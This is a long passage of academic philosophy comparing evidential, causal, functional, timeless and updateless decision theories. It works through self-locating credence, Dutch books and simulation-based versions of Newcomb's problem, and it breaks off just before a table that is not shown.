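*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a predictor. In the adapted version, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs no copy and pays the original $5 for choosing Left. On tails, it runs one copy and pays the original $2 for each instance, original or copy, that chooses Right. No other choice earns anything. The instances can't tell which they are, and both want the original to get the money.

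Before the toss, a policy of choosing Left is worth 1/2 · $5 = $2.50 and a policy of choosing Right is worth 1/2 · ($2 + $2) = $2, so Left is better.

An EDT agent that uses thirding gives heads a credence of 1/3 and tails 2/3 when it faces the choice. It also treats its choice as evidence that any other instance chooses the same way. Left is therefore worth 1/3 · $5, or about $1.67, and Right is worth 2/3 · $4, or about $2.67. The agent chooses Right and expects to gain a dollar over Left. Before the toss, it would have paid up to 50 cents to bind itself to Left.

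The agent has counted the second instance twice. Thirding gives the tails world extra weight because it contains two instances, and EDT then credits the agent's single choice with the payments for both.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability 0.075% and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. Judged in advance, two-boxing is better by $250 (K − 0.00075 · M). The evidential thirder assigns a credence of about 0.15% to the world with a copy, nearly double the true chance, and so concludes that one-boxing is better by $499. A causal halfer can make the opposite mistake, as it did when the chance of a copy was 0.15%.

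### Which credences suit which theory

The coin example separates the four combinations if we let the payment for Left vary. Call it x.

| | Value of Left | Value of Right | Chooses Left if x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy judged before the toss | x/2 | $2 | $4 |
| CDT with thirding | x/3 | $4/3 | $4 |
| EDT with halfing | x/2 | $2 | $4 |
| CDT with halfing | x/2 | $1 | $2 |
| EDT with thirding | x/3 | $8/3 | $8 |

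The causal rows leave out what the other instance earns, since the agent's choice doesn't affect it. CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing both choose Left at $5, and both switch at exactly the correct payment. CDT with halfing also chooses Left at $5, but it would still choose Left at $3, when Right is better.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs gave a general account of this in 2010, which Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out in a formula. Let P(W) be the probability of a possible world W before the experiment, N the number of instances in it, and X the net payoff there from accepting a bet once. An evidential halfer accepts the bet if

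Σ P(W) · N · X > 0.

An evidential halfer gets N from the payoff, because it assumes that every instance accepts. A causal thirder uses the same sum but gets N from its credences. An evidential thirder counts N twice, and a causal halfer doesn't count it at all.

Briggs used this to show that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had devised one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 bet that pays $30 on tails. At each waking, he sells her a $10 bet that pays $20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT regards all of these bets as fair, and small changes to the stakes would make them attractive. She loses $5 either way, since she spends $25 and gets back $20 after heads, and spends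 $35 and gets back $30 after tails.

A halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet because she reasons that she will buy it twice and lose $20 if the coin landed tails, but will gain only $10 if it landed heads. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, therefore argues that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

Causal theorists can also deny that such losses show irrationality. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz discusses a related game in which causal agents lose $5 each and evidential agents gain $5 on average. He points out that each causal agent is paired with another causal agent and, given what her partner does, would have lost $15 on average by choosing differently. Joyce defended Rachel in the same way.

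### Instances that observe different things

Halfing protects an evidential agent only if all the instances have the same information. In the coin example with $5 for Left, suppose the agent also sees a coloured wall. After heads, the original's wall is equally likely to be white or black. After tails, one instance sees white and the other sees black, with both assignments equally likely.

An agent that sees white can rule out only the case where the coin landed heads and the wall is black. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed tails in two of them, so on the standard version of halfing the agent's credence in heads is 1/3, the same as a thirder's. But the colour does not affect the payoffs, so choosing Right in front of a white wall is still strong evidence that the other instance chooses Right in front of a black one. The evidential halfer again compares $5/3 with $8/3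 and makes the wrong choice.

A halfer might reply that a coat of paint shouldn't change its credence in heads, and John Pittard has objected along these lines. One way to keep the credence at 1/2 is to treat the agent as a random draw from the instances in the actual world. The draw is certain to see white if the coin landed heads and the only wall is white, but has only a 1/2 chance of seeing white if it landed tails. Taking these chances into account brings the credence in heads back to 1/2, and the agent chooses Left.

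Conitzer's Dutch book gets round this reply by keeping the number of wakings fixed. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet:

- Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
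- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a bet that returns $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour.

If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whatever happens:

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets on waking | −$24 | +$9 and +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1 on average, so both causal and evidential agents take it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Each has a probability of 1/3, and halfers and thirders agree on this because each remaining possibility contains two wakings, one of them in a white room.

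A causal agent expects the waking bet to return 2/3 · $33 = $22, which is less than the bet's $24 price, so it refuses. An evidential agent reasons that if it accepts in the white room, it also accepts in the black room. It therefore gains $18 in total if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour, and loses only today's $24 if Tuesday's room is grey. Its expected gain is 2/3 · $18 − 1/3 · $24 = $4, so it accepts. It reasons the same way in a black room, so its loss is certain.

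Accepting the waking bets loses $3 on average when judged in advance. The evidential agent goes wrong because seeing white rules out the only case in which the bet in the black room loses, which is when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. The agent's calculation therefore includes that bet's gains but not its losses.

### Can the evidential agent avoid the loss?

Conitzer thinks an evidential agent should treat its choice in a white room as evidence about its choice in a black one, unless there is some special reason to think that colour affects the decision. Similarly, if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. The connection needn't be perfect, since the agent accepts the bet whenever accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by more than a third.

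The bookmaker also isn't exploiting private information. Some Dutch books against thirders work only if the bookmaker knows that it is Monday, and losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational. This bookmaker could go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty and still know which bet to offer. Beauty will accept even if she knows his whole strategy from the start.

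The same loss can occur without amnesia. In another version, two women wake in separate rooms, one only in the white room and the other only in the black. They think alike, can't communicate and share a bank account. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this pair irrational, because groups of rational people can do badly together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, these two want exactly the same thing. An original and a copy that both act for the original's benefit are in the same position if the predictor gives them rooms of different colours.

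Schwarz's defence of causal agents doesn't help here. If the woman in the black room is going to accept, the woman in the white room still loses $2 on average by accepting (2/3 · $9 − 1/3 · $24 = −$2), so she would do better to refuse.

Conitzer allows that evidential theorists might defend their theory only in cases where an act is evidence about something other than a similar choice, such as a brain lesion or a demon's forecast. But if the demon makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, the forecast depends on a similar choice. This narrower defense therefore doesn't cover predictors that simulate the agent, which matter most here.

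### Generalised double halving

Another response is to fix both the credence rule and the range of choices that count as evidence. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that forget what they knew or did earlier. An original and its copy fit this description if we treat them as one agent choosing twice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of an AI agent that must act in the real world without knowing how it acted in a simulated test.

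The credence rule is called generalised double halving. Let h be a complete course of events, from the start of the problem to the final payoff, and let O be what the agent now observes. If at least one instance observes O in the course of h, the agent's credence in h is

P(h) / P(at least one instance observes O).

Otherwise its credence in h is zero. Both probabilities are priors, conditional on the agent's policy. The number of instances that observe O makes no difference.

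Under EDT, the agent then considers what would happen if every instance that observes O made a certain choice, while instances that observe anything else kept to the existing policy. The choice can't affect whether anyone observes O for the first time, so the denominator stays the same. It also can't affect the courses of events in which nobody observes O. The agent therefore ranks its options exactly as it would have ranked them in advance, holding the rest of its policy fixed. If its policy was already the best available, it has no reason to depart from it. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for any finite problem of this kind. CDT with thirding has the same property.

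This protects the agent from Conitzer's bookmaker. In a white room, it now counts only the current bet, which loses $2 on average, so it refuses.

As a theory of belief, however, double halving has odd consequences. Suppose the predictor runs a copy only on tails, then truthfully tells the original that it is the original. A halfer starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each instance after tails. The usual rule for learning is to discard the possibilities the evidence rules out and scale up the rest, which would raise heads to 2/3. Double halving leaves it at 1/2, because an original hears this message whichever way the coin lands. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out a different problem for halfers who follow the usual rule, using the equivalent case in which Beauty is told that it is Monday. She could pay $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 on tails, then $20 on Monday for one that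 returns $30 on heads, and lose $5 however the coin lands.

Double halving's result in the coloured walls case is harder to accept. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the agent looks at the wall and 1/3 afterwards, whichever colour the agent sees. The agent can foresee this change and knows that the colour is irrelevant to the coin. Briggs counts a similar case, Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, against halfing.

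The agent chooses Left in both cases, so the change does no harm to its decisions. After tails, its choice counts for both instances if the walls are blank but for only one if they are coloured, and the lower credence in heads with coloured walls compensates exactly for this difference. This suggests that the numbers are better understood as weights in a calculation than as the agent's actual confidence in heads.

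Holding the rest of the policy fixed can also keep an agent in a bad policy. Suppose the predictor always runs two instances, one in a white room and one in a black room. It pays the original $10 if both choose Left, $1 if both choose Right and nothing if they differ. An agent whose policy is always to choose Right would not switch to Left in the white room, since the choices would then differ and it would earn nothing. Always choosing Right is therefore stable, as is the much better policy of always choosing Left. An agent that treated its choice as evidence about the other room would choose Left and get the $10, but the same reasoning loses money to Conitzer's bookmaker. An agent could succeed in both cases by choosing a policy for the two rooms together, using the probabilities it had at the start, but its choice would then ignore what it had since learned.

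### What the pairings can settle

Conitzer warns against inferring that a belief is true because acting on it makes money, and so against concluding that causal theorists should believe in thirding and evidential theorists in halfing. In one of his games, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she follows CDT and is sure that she does the same thing at both of the other wakings. Whichever button she presses at those two, pressing Right this time earns her $100 more than pressing Left, so she always presses Right and ends up with $100.

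Conitzer then adds a 1% chance that she is instead playing a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. If she mistakenly thought this chance was 99%, she would always press Left and earn more on average, but nobody would conclude from this that 99% was the correct credence.

Two errors can therefore cancel out and produce a good result, which is how a causal thirder would explain an evidential halfer's success. To assess reflective consistency, we have to test a decision theory together with a rule for self-locating credence. An agent that accepts thirding on other grounds, as Neal does, has a reason to avoid EDT before any scan takes place, even though EDT takes one box in the standard problem. An agent committed to EDT has to adopt credences that it may not be able to believe.

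## Treating the copy and the original as one computation

A functional decision theory (FDT) agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that the copy and the original both compute. It doesn't need to work out which one it is, so FDT needs no rule for self-locating credence. In the coin example with $5 for Left, the agent keeps the probabilities it had before the toss, so it chooses Left whatever it believes about being the copy.

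### The formula and the procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT by changing a formula for CDT. In the version of CDT they use, which follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G showing what causes what, and an observation x. It chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

E stands for expected value and V for the payoff. The "do" operator sets the act to a, recalculates everything the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the contents of the opaque box.

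FDT applies the operator to a different part of the graph:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

On the right-hand side, "FDT(P, G, x)" names a node that stands for the output of the agent's own calculation. The formula refers to itself, but this is harmless because the agent can have a node for its output before it knows what the output is. The graph now has to show mathematical dependence as well as causation.

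In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky explains why a causal graph might need a node for the result of a computation. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both multiplying 123 by 456, and you know the exact physical state in which each started. By the usual rules for causal graphs, you should then learn nothing about one display from looking at the other. But if the display on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. You didn't know the product beforehand, and a node for it, with an arrow to each display, accounts for the connection.

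Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It includes ordinary causation, as when a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, but not mere correlation, as when two calculators both happen to be pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases its version of FDT on the same relation.

To apply the formula to Newcomb's problem with R = 0.99, the agent evaluates each possible output in turn:

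- If the output is "one box", the original takes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. This is worth $990,000.
- If the output is "both boxes", the original takes both and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. This is worth $11,000.

The agent therefore takes one box. EDT gives the same two values, but EDT and FDT differ on the gene test. An FDT agent's graph has no arrow from its output to its genes, so the agent takes both boxes in that test, as a CDT agent does.

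One-boxing is ratifiable by FDT's own standard because it remains the best choice when the agent expects to make it. Such an agent is nearly sure that the million is there. But to evaluate taking both boxes, it supposes that the function's output is "both boxes". Under that supposition, the copy took both boxes too, so the million is almost certainly missing.

### One output with two effects

A simulation-aware CDT agent thinks its choice determines either the forecast or what the original takes, depending on which instance it is. An FDT agent thinks its output determines both. If the predictor runs one exact copy and never makes a mistake, the theories compare as follows:

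| | Simulation-aware CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice determines if the agent is the copy | The forecast | The forecast and what the original takes |
| What the choice determines if the agent is the original | What the original takes | The forecast and what the original takes |
| Advantage of one box | r · M − (1 − r) · K | M − K |
| Advantage at r = 1/2 | $499,500 | $999,000 |

FDT's calculation is the same before the scan and at the moment of choice. It does not include r, so an agent that is certain it is the original still takes one box. If an agent is sure that its copy would not be conscious, and therefore that it is the original, CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT still recommends one, because the copy computes the same function whether or not it is conscious.

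The copy also needn't care about the original. Suppose the agent wants money only for itself, and the copy gets nothing either way. Taking one box is worth (1 − r) · M and taking both is worth (1 − r) · K. At r = 1/2, these come to $500,000 and $500. Taking one box is better unless the agent is certain that it is the copy, in which case both choices are worth nothing to it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz prefers to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz accepts that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. However, if the predictor runs copies of the agent, simulation-aware CDT recommends that such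 an agent take only one box.

### What the agent takes itself to be

FDT grew out of several earlier theories, which differ in what the agent identifies with and in whether it updates its probabilities on its observations before choosing.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent regards itself as that computation wherever it runs, including inside a predictor. It updates on what it knows, then considers what would follow from each possible output.

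Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, represents the world as a program that runs the agent's program in one or more places, for example once inside the predictor and once in front of the boxes. The agent chooses a response to every observation it might make, and judges these responses by the probabilities it started with, without updating on what it observes. In a reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, says that UDT does best in the sense that it achieves the highest expected value by its own prior.

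Updating can make an agent unstable. In counterfactual mugging, a coin lands tails and the agent must decide whether to give up a small sum, knowing that it would have won a large sum on heads if it were the sort of agent that pays on tails. Before the toss, it would want to be that sort of agent, but after updating on tails it sees no reason to pay.

An FDT agent that sees x considers different outputs for the input x. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, though they think this matters only in some problems with several agents. It also matters in the game with two coloured rooms, where an agent that varies its output for one room at a time can be stuck with the worse policy.

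Drescher would rather not identify himself with a computation, so he reformulates TDT. He treats himself as one of several physical agents running roughly the same computation, and asks what would be true if he performed a certain act. His answer includes everything that TDT counts as depending on the shared computation. He believes this version gives the same recommendations but is easier to accept for people who think in terms of their own actions. It also allows a direct comparison with CDT, which starts from the same physical act but holds more of the world fixed.

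In Drescher's version, the original and the copy can be two different agents with different interests, provided that what one does depends, in the relevant sense, on what the other does. He agrees with Wei Dai about updating. He argued in *Good and Real* (2006) for giving up a small sum in a case like counterfactual mugging, and he recommends using the original probabilities for decisions in general.

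| | What the agent takes itself to be | What it does with an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Drescher | One physical agent among several that compute alike | Keeps its original probabilities |
| TDT | A computation, wherever it runs | Updates on it, then chooses |
| UDT | A program, wherever the world runs it | Follows the response that was best by its original probabilities |
| FDT | A function whose output it chooses | Uses it to select which output to vary or, in the preferred version, applies a policy to it |

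UDT also restricts what an agent can care about. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that a UDT agent ranks whole histories of the world, with no marker for "me". Two instances of the same program must therefore have the same preferences. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where the copy has nothing to lose, but it would matter for someone in Dr. Evil's position, who cares about avoiding torture himself and not about what happens to his duplicate.

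An FDT agent's choice can also seem to control what unrelated people do, or what its own ancestors did. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a man who follows CDT has none and leads a better life. A commenter objected that if every generation matched the last exactly, the line of miserable parents who made the same choice would have to go back forever. Schwarz replied that he assumed only a significant chance of a match. His example counts against FDT if we think the man should ignore the possibility that he never existed, because he knows he exists.

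### Whether FDT endorses itself

An agent's *dependence function*, D, maps each policy π that the agent might have to the behaviour of whatever predicts or resembles the agent. Suppose that the agent knows D and that the payoff depends only on π and D(π). The version of FDT that chooses policies then selects the π with the highest expected value, U(π, D(π)), under the agent's initial probabilities. Any other decision theory would give the agent some policy π′, whose value, U(π′, D(π′)), can't be higher, so the agent has no reason to switch.

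With one exact copy, D fills the opaque box with probability p, so always taking only that box is the best policy for either instance, both before the scan and at the moment of choice. The time of the scan makes no difference, so an FDT agent doesn't make an exception for early scans, as Son-of-CDT does.

The agent can still respond to information that only the original has. Suppose a light comes on in the real room after the scan, and the agent knows that the copy never sees it. The best policy is to take one box if the light is off and both if it is on, which gets the original $1,001,000. FDT recommends this policy before the scan and still recommends taking both boxes once the light is on, so its recommendations before and after the scan agree.

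This argument is very short because its assumptions leave little to prove. Demski makes a similar claim for UDT in single-player extensive-form games, which are decision trees with one player, who may not know which point in the tree has been reached. In these games, the player's reasoning can affect the payoff only through the player's actions.

The published claims for FDT and TDT are more cautious than the argument might suggest. Yudkowsky says in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT is reflectively consistent for problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes and not otherwise on its algorithm. He adds in his 2010 paper that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent "on a large class of problems". Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is, "so far as we know", reflectively stable in fair problems, but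 they give no proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem, but they admit that this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and other agents may not, even though the punishment depends only on what each agent does. Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral definition of fairness, since causal decision theorists can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair.

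A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* devised a case in which a TDT agent would want to replace its own theory. Three programs take part in a prisoner's dilemma. Two run TDT, and you choose the third. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program or yours, and knows which theory yours follows. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

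If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program gets 2.5 on average if it cooperates, because it gets 5 if it meets the other TDT program and nothing if it meets yours. It gets 1 if it defects, because the other TDT program would then defect too. So the TDT programs cooperate, and yours gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. A TDT agent would therefore submit a CDT program, and if it had to play the game itself, it would rewrite itself to defect.

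Yudkowsky replied that this falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the other players respond to how your decision depends on theirs and not just to what you decide. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to discourage people from doing so, and said it was an open question who acts first in such cases. The example shows that self-endorsement can fail when other agents reason about the agent's algorithm, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that runs one copy and looks only at which boxes it takes.

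### When two processes compute the same function

An FDT agent needs to know which processes compute its decision function. These are easy to identify if the predictor runs an exact duplicate of the agent's program on the same input. MacAskill argues that in general there is no fact of the matter about whether a process computes a given function.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one would not. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreign convention is that a minus sign marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a calculator runs depends on how we interpret its symbols, and that the same is true of a predictor's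 simulation. FDT would then recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each answer from one corresponds to exactly one answer from the other. If the original outputs "two-box" and the copy outputs "deux boîtes", we can still compare the result with what would happen if they output "one-box" and "une boîte". Their differences in weight or speed don't matter because they don't affect the payoff.

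Suppose the predictor runs a near-copy of the agent's program that reverses the answer at the end, and the predictor takes the reversed answer at face value. If the agent's function outputs "one box", the copy outputs "both boxes" and the original gets nothing. If the function outputs "both boxes", the copy outputs "one box" and the original gets $1,001,000. An FDT agent that knows about the reversal should therefore take both boxes. If the predictor also knows about the reversal and corrects for it, the agent should take one box. In each case, the right choice depends on how the predictor's response varies with the agent's output, which follows from how the predictor interprets the copy's answer. It doesn't depend on whether we say that the near-copy runs "the same algorithm".

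This deals with notation but not with MacAskill's broader point. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes many things at once, because its states can be matched to the steps of a calculation in many ways. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with its choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out and that nobody has one. But he thinks that even outside decision theory we need a fact about which computations are running, for example to say which systems can suffer. Simulation-aware CDT raises a related question, since an agent that wonders whether it is the copy has to judge whether the copy has experiences like its own.

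Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill's example is a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes here, and MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Several of his critics accept the recommendation, because the agent's choice doesn't change their nationality, which is all the predictor uses. Neal also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories. Demski adds that the link between the agent's reasoning and the prediction might be partial. If a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they reason about the boxes, supposing that one of them chooses differently might mean supposing that everyone in that tenth does, though this might still be too few people to change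 the prediction.

MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter as much as FDT implies. Suppose a condition of the brain both inclines people to take one box and, by some mechanism, puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. We could make the mechanism gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor studying the brain and working out what the person will do. At some point along the way, FDT switches to recommending one box.

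One reply is that any theory that picks the best option will sometimes switch abruptly. If a hotel slowly raises its price, at some point you should choose another. But the two hotels are about equally good when you switch, whereas the value of taking one box would jump by nearly a million dollars at MacAskill's point if computing the same function were all or nothing. Defenders of FDT therefore need dependence to come in degrees, or at least need the agent to be unsure about it.

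Let s be the agent's credence that the forecast depends on its output as it would with an exact copy, and suppose that otherwise the forecast doesn't depend on its output at all. Taking one box is then better by

s · M − K,

which rises smoothly with s and is positive when s exceeds 0.001. An FDT agent can therefore have serious doubts about whether a rough model computes its function and still take one box. Smaller stakes demand more confidence. In retro blackmail, if the researcher would otherwise release the virus, refusing is better only when s exceeds 1/3. This answers the charge of discontinuity, but if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about which algorithm a process runs, it isn't clear what s is a credence in.

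### What a program would have done otherwise

Even when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, FDT requires the agent to reason about outputs that its program doesn't produce. A fixed program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program outputs "one box", the supposition that it outputs "both boxes" is mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337.

Schwarz gives three reasons why nobody knows how to do this properly:

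- In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If the program had output "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also be full, and it would contain a round square.
- An agent that supposes the falsehood but remains certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because basic arithmetic can imply that the supposition is false.
- It is unclear what to hold fixed. If the program had given a different answer to this problem, would it also have given different answers to others?

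MacAskill adds that the nearest world with different arithmetic would presumably have very different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms, and that an agent choosing between boxes doesn't need to imagine such a world. He says FDT remains a "promissory note" until somebody explains which suppositions it relies on.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT. Their formula takes the graph as given, and they call inferring such graphs from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which of the two is false, whereas an agent that has worked out that FDT recommends one box knows which of its suppositions is false.

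Drescher shows how an agent can go wrong if it tries to avoid the problem by treating its output as uncertain and using ordinary conditional probabilities. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 if a certain statement is false and nothing if it is true. The agent gives the statement a probability of 0.1, so A seems to be worth 9. But an agent that is certain it will choose B can consistently believe that the statement would probably be true if it chose A. Given that belief, A is worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it predicted.

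Under another approach, one calculation depends on another if the agent can infer the first result from the second. Drescher found a counterexample to the version of TDT that used this definition. A predictor puts the million in a transparent box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would take one box on seeing the million, or a certain digit of pi is zero. The agent sees the million but hasn't calculated the digit. It can infer that the digit isn't zero if it takes one box and is zero if it takes both. If it treats the digit as depending on its choice, the million is there either way, so it takes both boxes, even though no choice affects the digits of pi. Before the agent sees the box, the chance that the digit is zero is one in ten, so the expected payoff is about $900,000 for taking one box on seeing the million and about $101,000 for taking both.

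One proposed fix was to treat mathematical facts differently if the agent learned them by observation, as it does here by looking at the box. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. If a computer proves a theorem and displays the result, someone who reads the screen has learned the theorem both by observation and by mathematical proof.

There has been some progress. Demski cites logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims the agent hasn't yet settled and doesn't require it to be certain of everything its beliefs imply. This partly answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence, but Demski says that so far it yields something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to what FDT needs. He also points to simple models in which a deterministic agent considers the possibilities it can't disprove. He thinks the difficulty would be damning if another theory avoided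 it, but argues that EDT also struggles with agents that can prove what they will do. He originally made a similar argument against CDT, on the grounds that physics is mathematics, but later withdrew it.

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here", which is false of a one-boxer but not impossible. This supposition seems to be enough for a predictor that scans the agent. If the agent had been a two-boxer all along, the scan would have recorded a two-boxer, the copy would have taken both boxes, and the opaque box would be empty, all without contradicting arithmetic.

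Schwarz's suggestion differs from FDT on how to treat a twin with a separate origin. Suppose engineers on another planet happened to write the same program as this agent's. Their program would have been the same even if this agent's had been different, so an agent using Schwarz's supposition would have no reason to cooperate with that twin in a prisoner's dilemma, while an FDT agent would cooperate. The supposition also needs a rule about what to hold fixed. In the gene test, an agent that imagines having been a one-boxer all along might also imagine having been born with the one-boxing gene, and then take one box for the same reason an EDT agent does.

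## After the agent sees what the predictor did

So far the agent has chosen without knowing what the predictor did. If it can look first, it will find it much harder to keep to the policy it wanted beforehand. A policy may be worth having for its effects across several possible situations. Once the agent sees which situation it is in, a theory that updates on the observation gives no weight to the others, so the agent may no longer have a reason to follow the policy. This happens to EDT in Newcomb's problem once the agent can see into the box.

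### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in its box if it expects that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million.

A CDT agent that is certain it is the original takes both boxes, as it always does. An EDT agent with the same certainty now does so too, because it can see what is in the box, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory nearly always find the box empty.

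With R = 0.99, a policy of always taking both boxes is worth $11,000 on average. A policy of leaving the $1,000 if the million is there, and taking the $1,000 if it isn't, is worth $990,010. Before the scan, both agents would pay up to the difference, $979,010, to bind themselves to the second policy.

The EDT agent would also pay not to look. With a blindfold on, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and take one box, for an expected $990,000. So it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided that the predictor foresaw its use. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off. A CDT agent wouldn't pay for the blindfold, since it would take both boxes with or without it.

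An FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the thousand. It uses what it sees only to identify which output to vary, namely the one its function gives for a full box. If that output is "one box", the predictor has probably filled the box and the agent can expect $990,010. If it is "both boxes", the predictor has probably left the box empty and the agent can expect $11,000. So when the agent considers taking both boxes, it supposes that it would probably have seen an empty box, even though it is looking at a full one. Schwarz thinks that taking both is the rational choice here, though he accepts that most people who choose this way leave with $1,000.

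### What the predictor shows the copy

To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a predictor that works by simulation has to show the copy a full box. So an agent that sees a million dollars can't be sure it is the original. Assume that the predictor runs one exact copy and makes no mistakes, that the copy wants the original to get the money, and that the original takes the thousand if it finds the other box empty.

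Suppose a simulation-aware CDT agent expects to take both boxes. Then its simulated copy takes both, the predictor leaves the real box empty, and the original never sees a full one. So if the agent sees a full box, the agent must be the copy. But the copy does better for the original by taking one box, because the predictor then puts a million in the real box. Two-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, since an agent that expects to two-box has a reason to one-box.

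The general calculation gives the same result. Let p be the probability with which the agent expects to take one box on seeing the million. The copy always sees a full box and the original sees one with probability p, so the agent's credence in being the copy is 1/(1 + p). Thirding and the standard version of halfing agree on this, because there are always two instances. Taking one box gains M − pK for the original if the agent is the copy and loses K if it is the original, so on average it is better by

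(M − 2pK) / (1 + p).

This advantage is positive for every p. At p = 1 the credence is 1/2 and the advantage is $499,000, so one-boxing is ratifiable. Occasional errors make little difference. If an assistant fills the real box wrongly 1% of the time, the original will sometimes see a million even if its policy is to two-box. An agent that expects to take both boxes is then only 99% sure it is the copy, but it would still gain about $970,000 on average by taking one.

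EDT also changes its recommendation if the agent thinks it may be the copy. With a perfect predictor, only a copy could take both boxes after seeing a million, so taking both would prove that the original will get $1,000, while taking one would mean that the original gets $1,000,000. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that this kind of uncertainty makes the reasoning of decision theories "more updateless".

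The effect depends on what the predictor shows the copy. In the following table, the predictor fills the real box if the copy takes only one box, whatever the copy saw.

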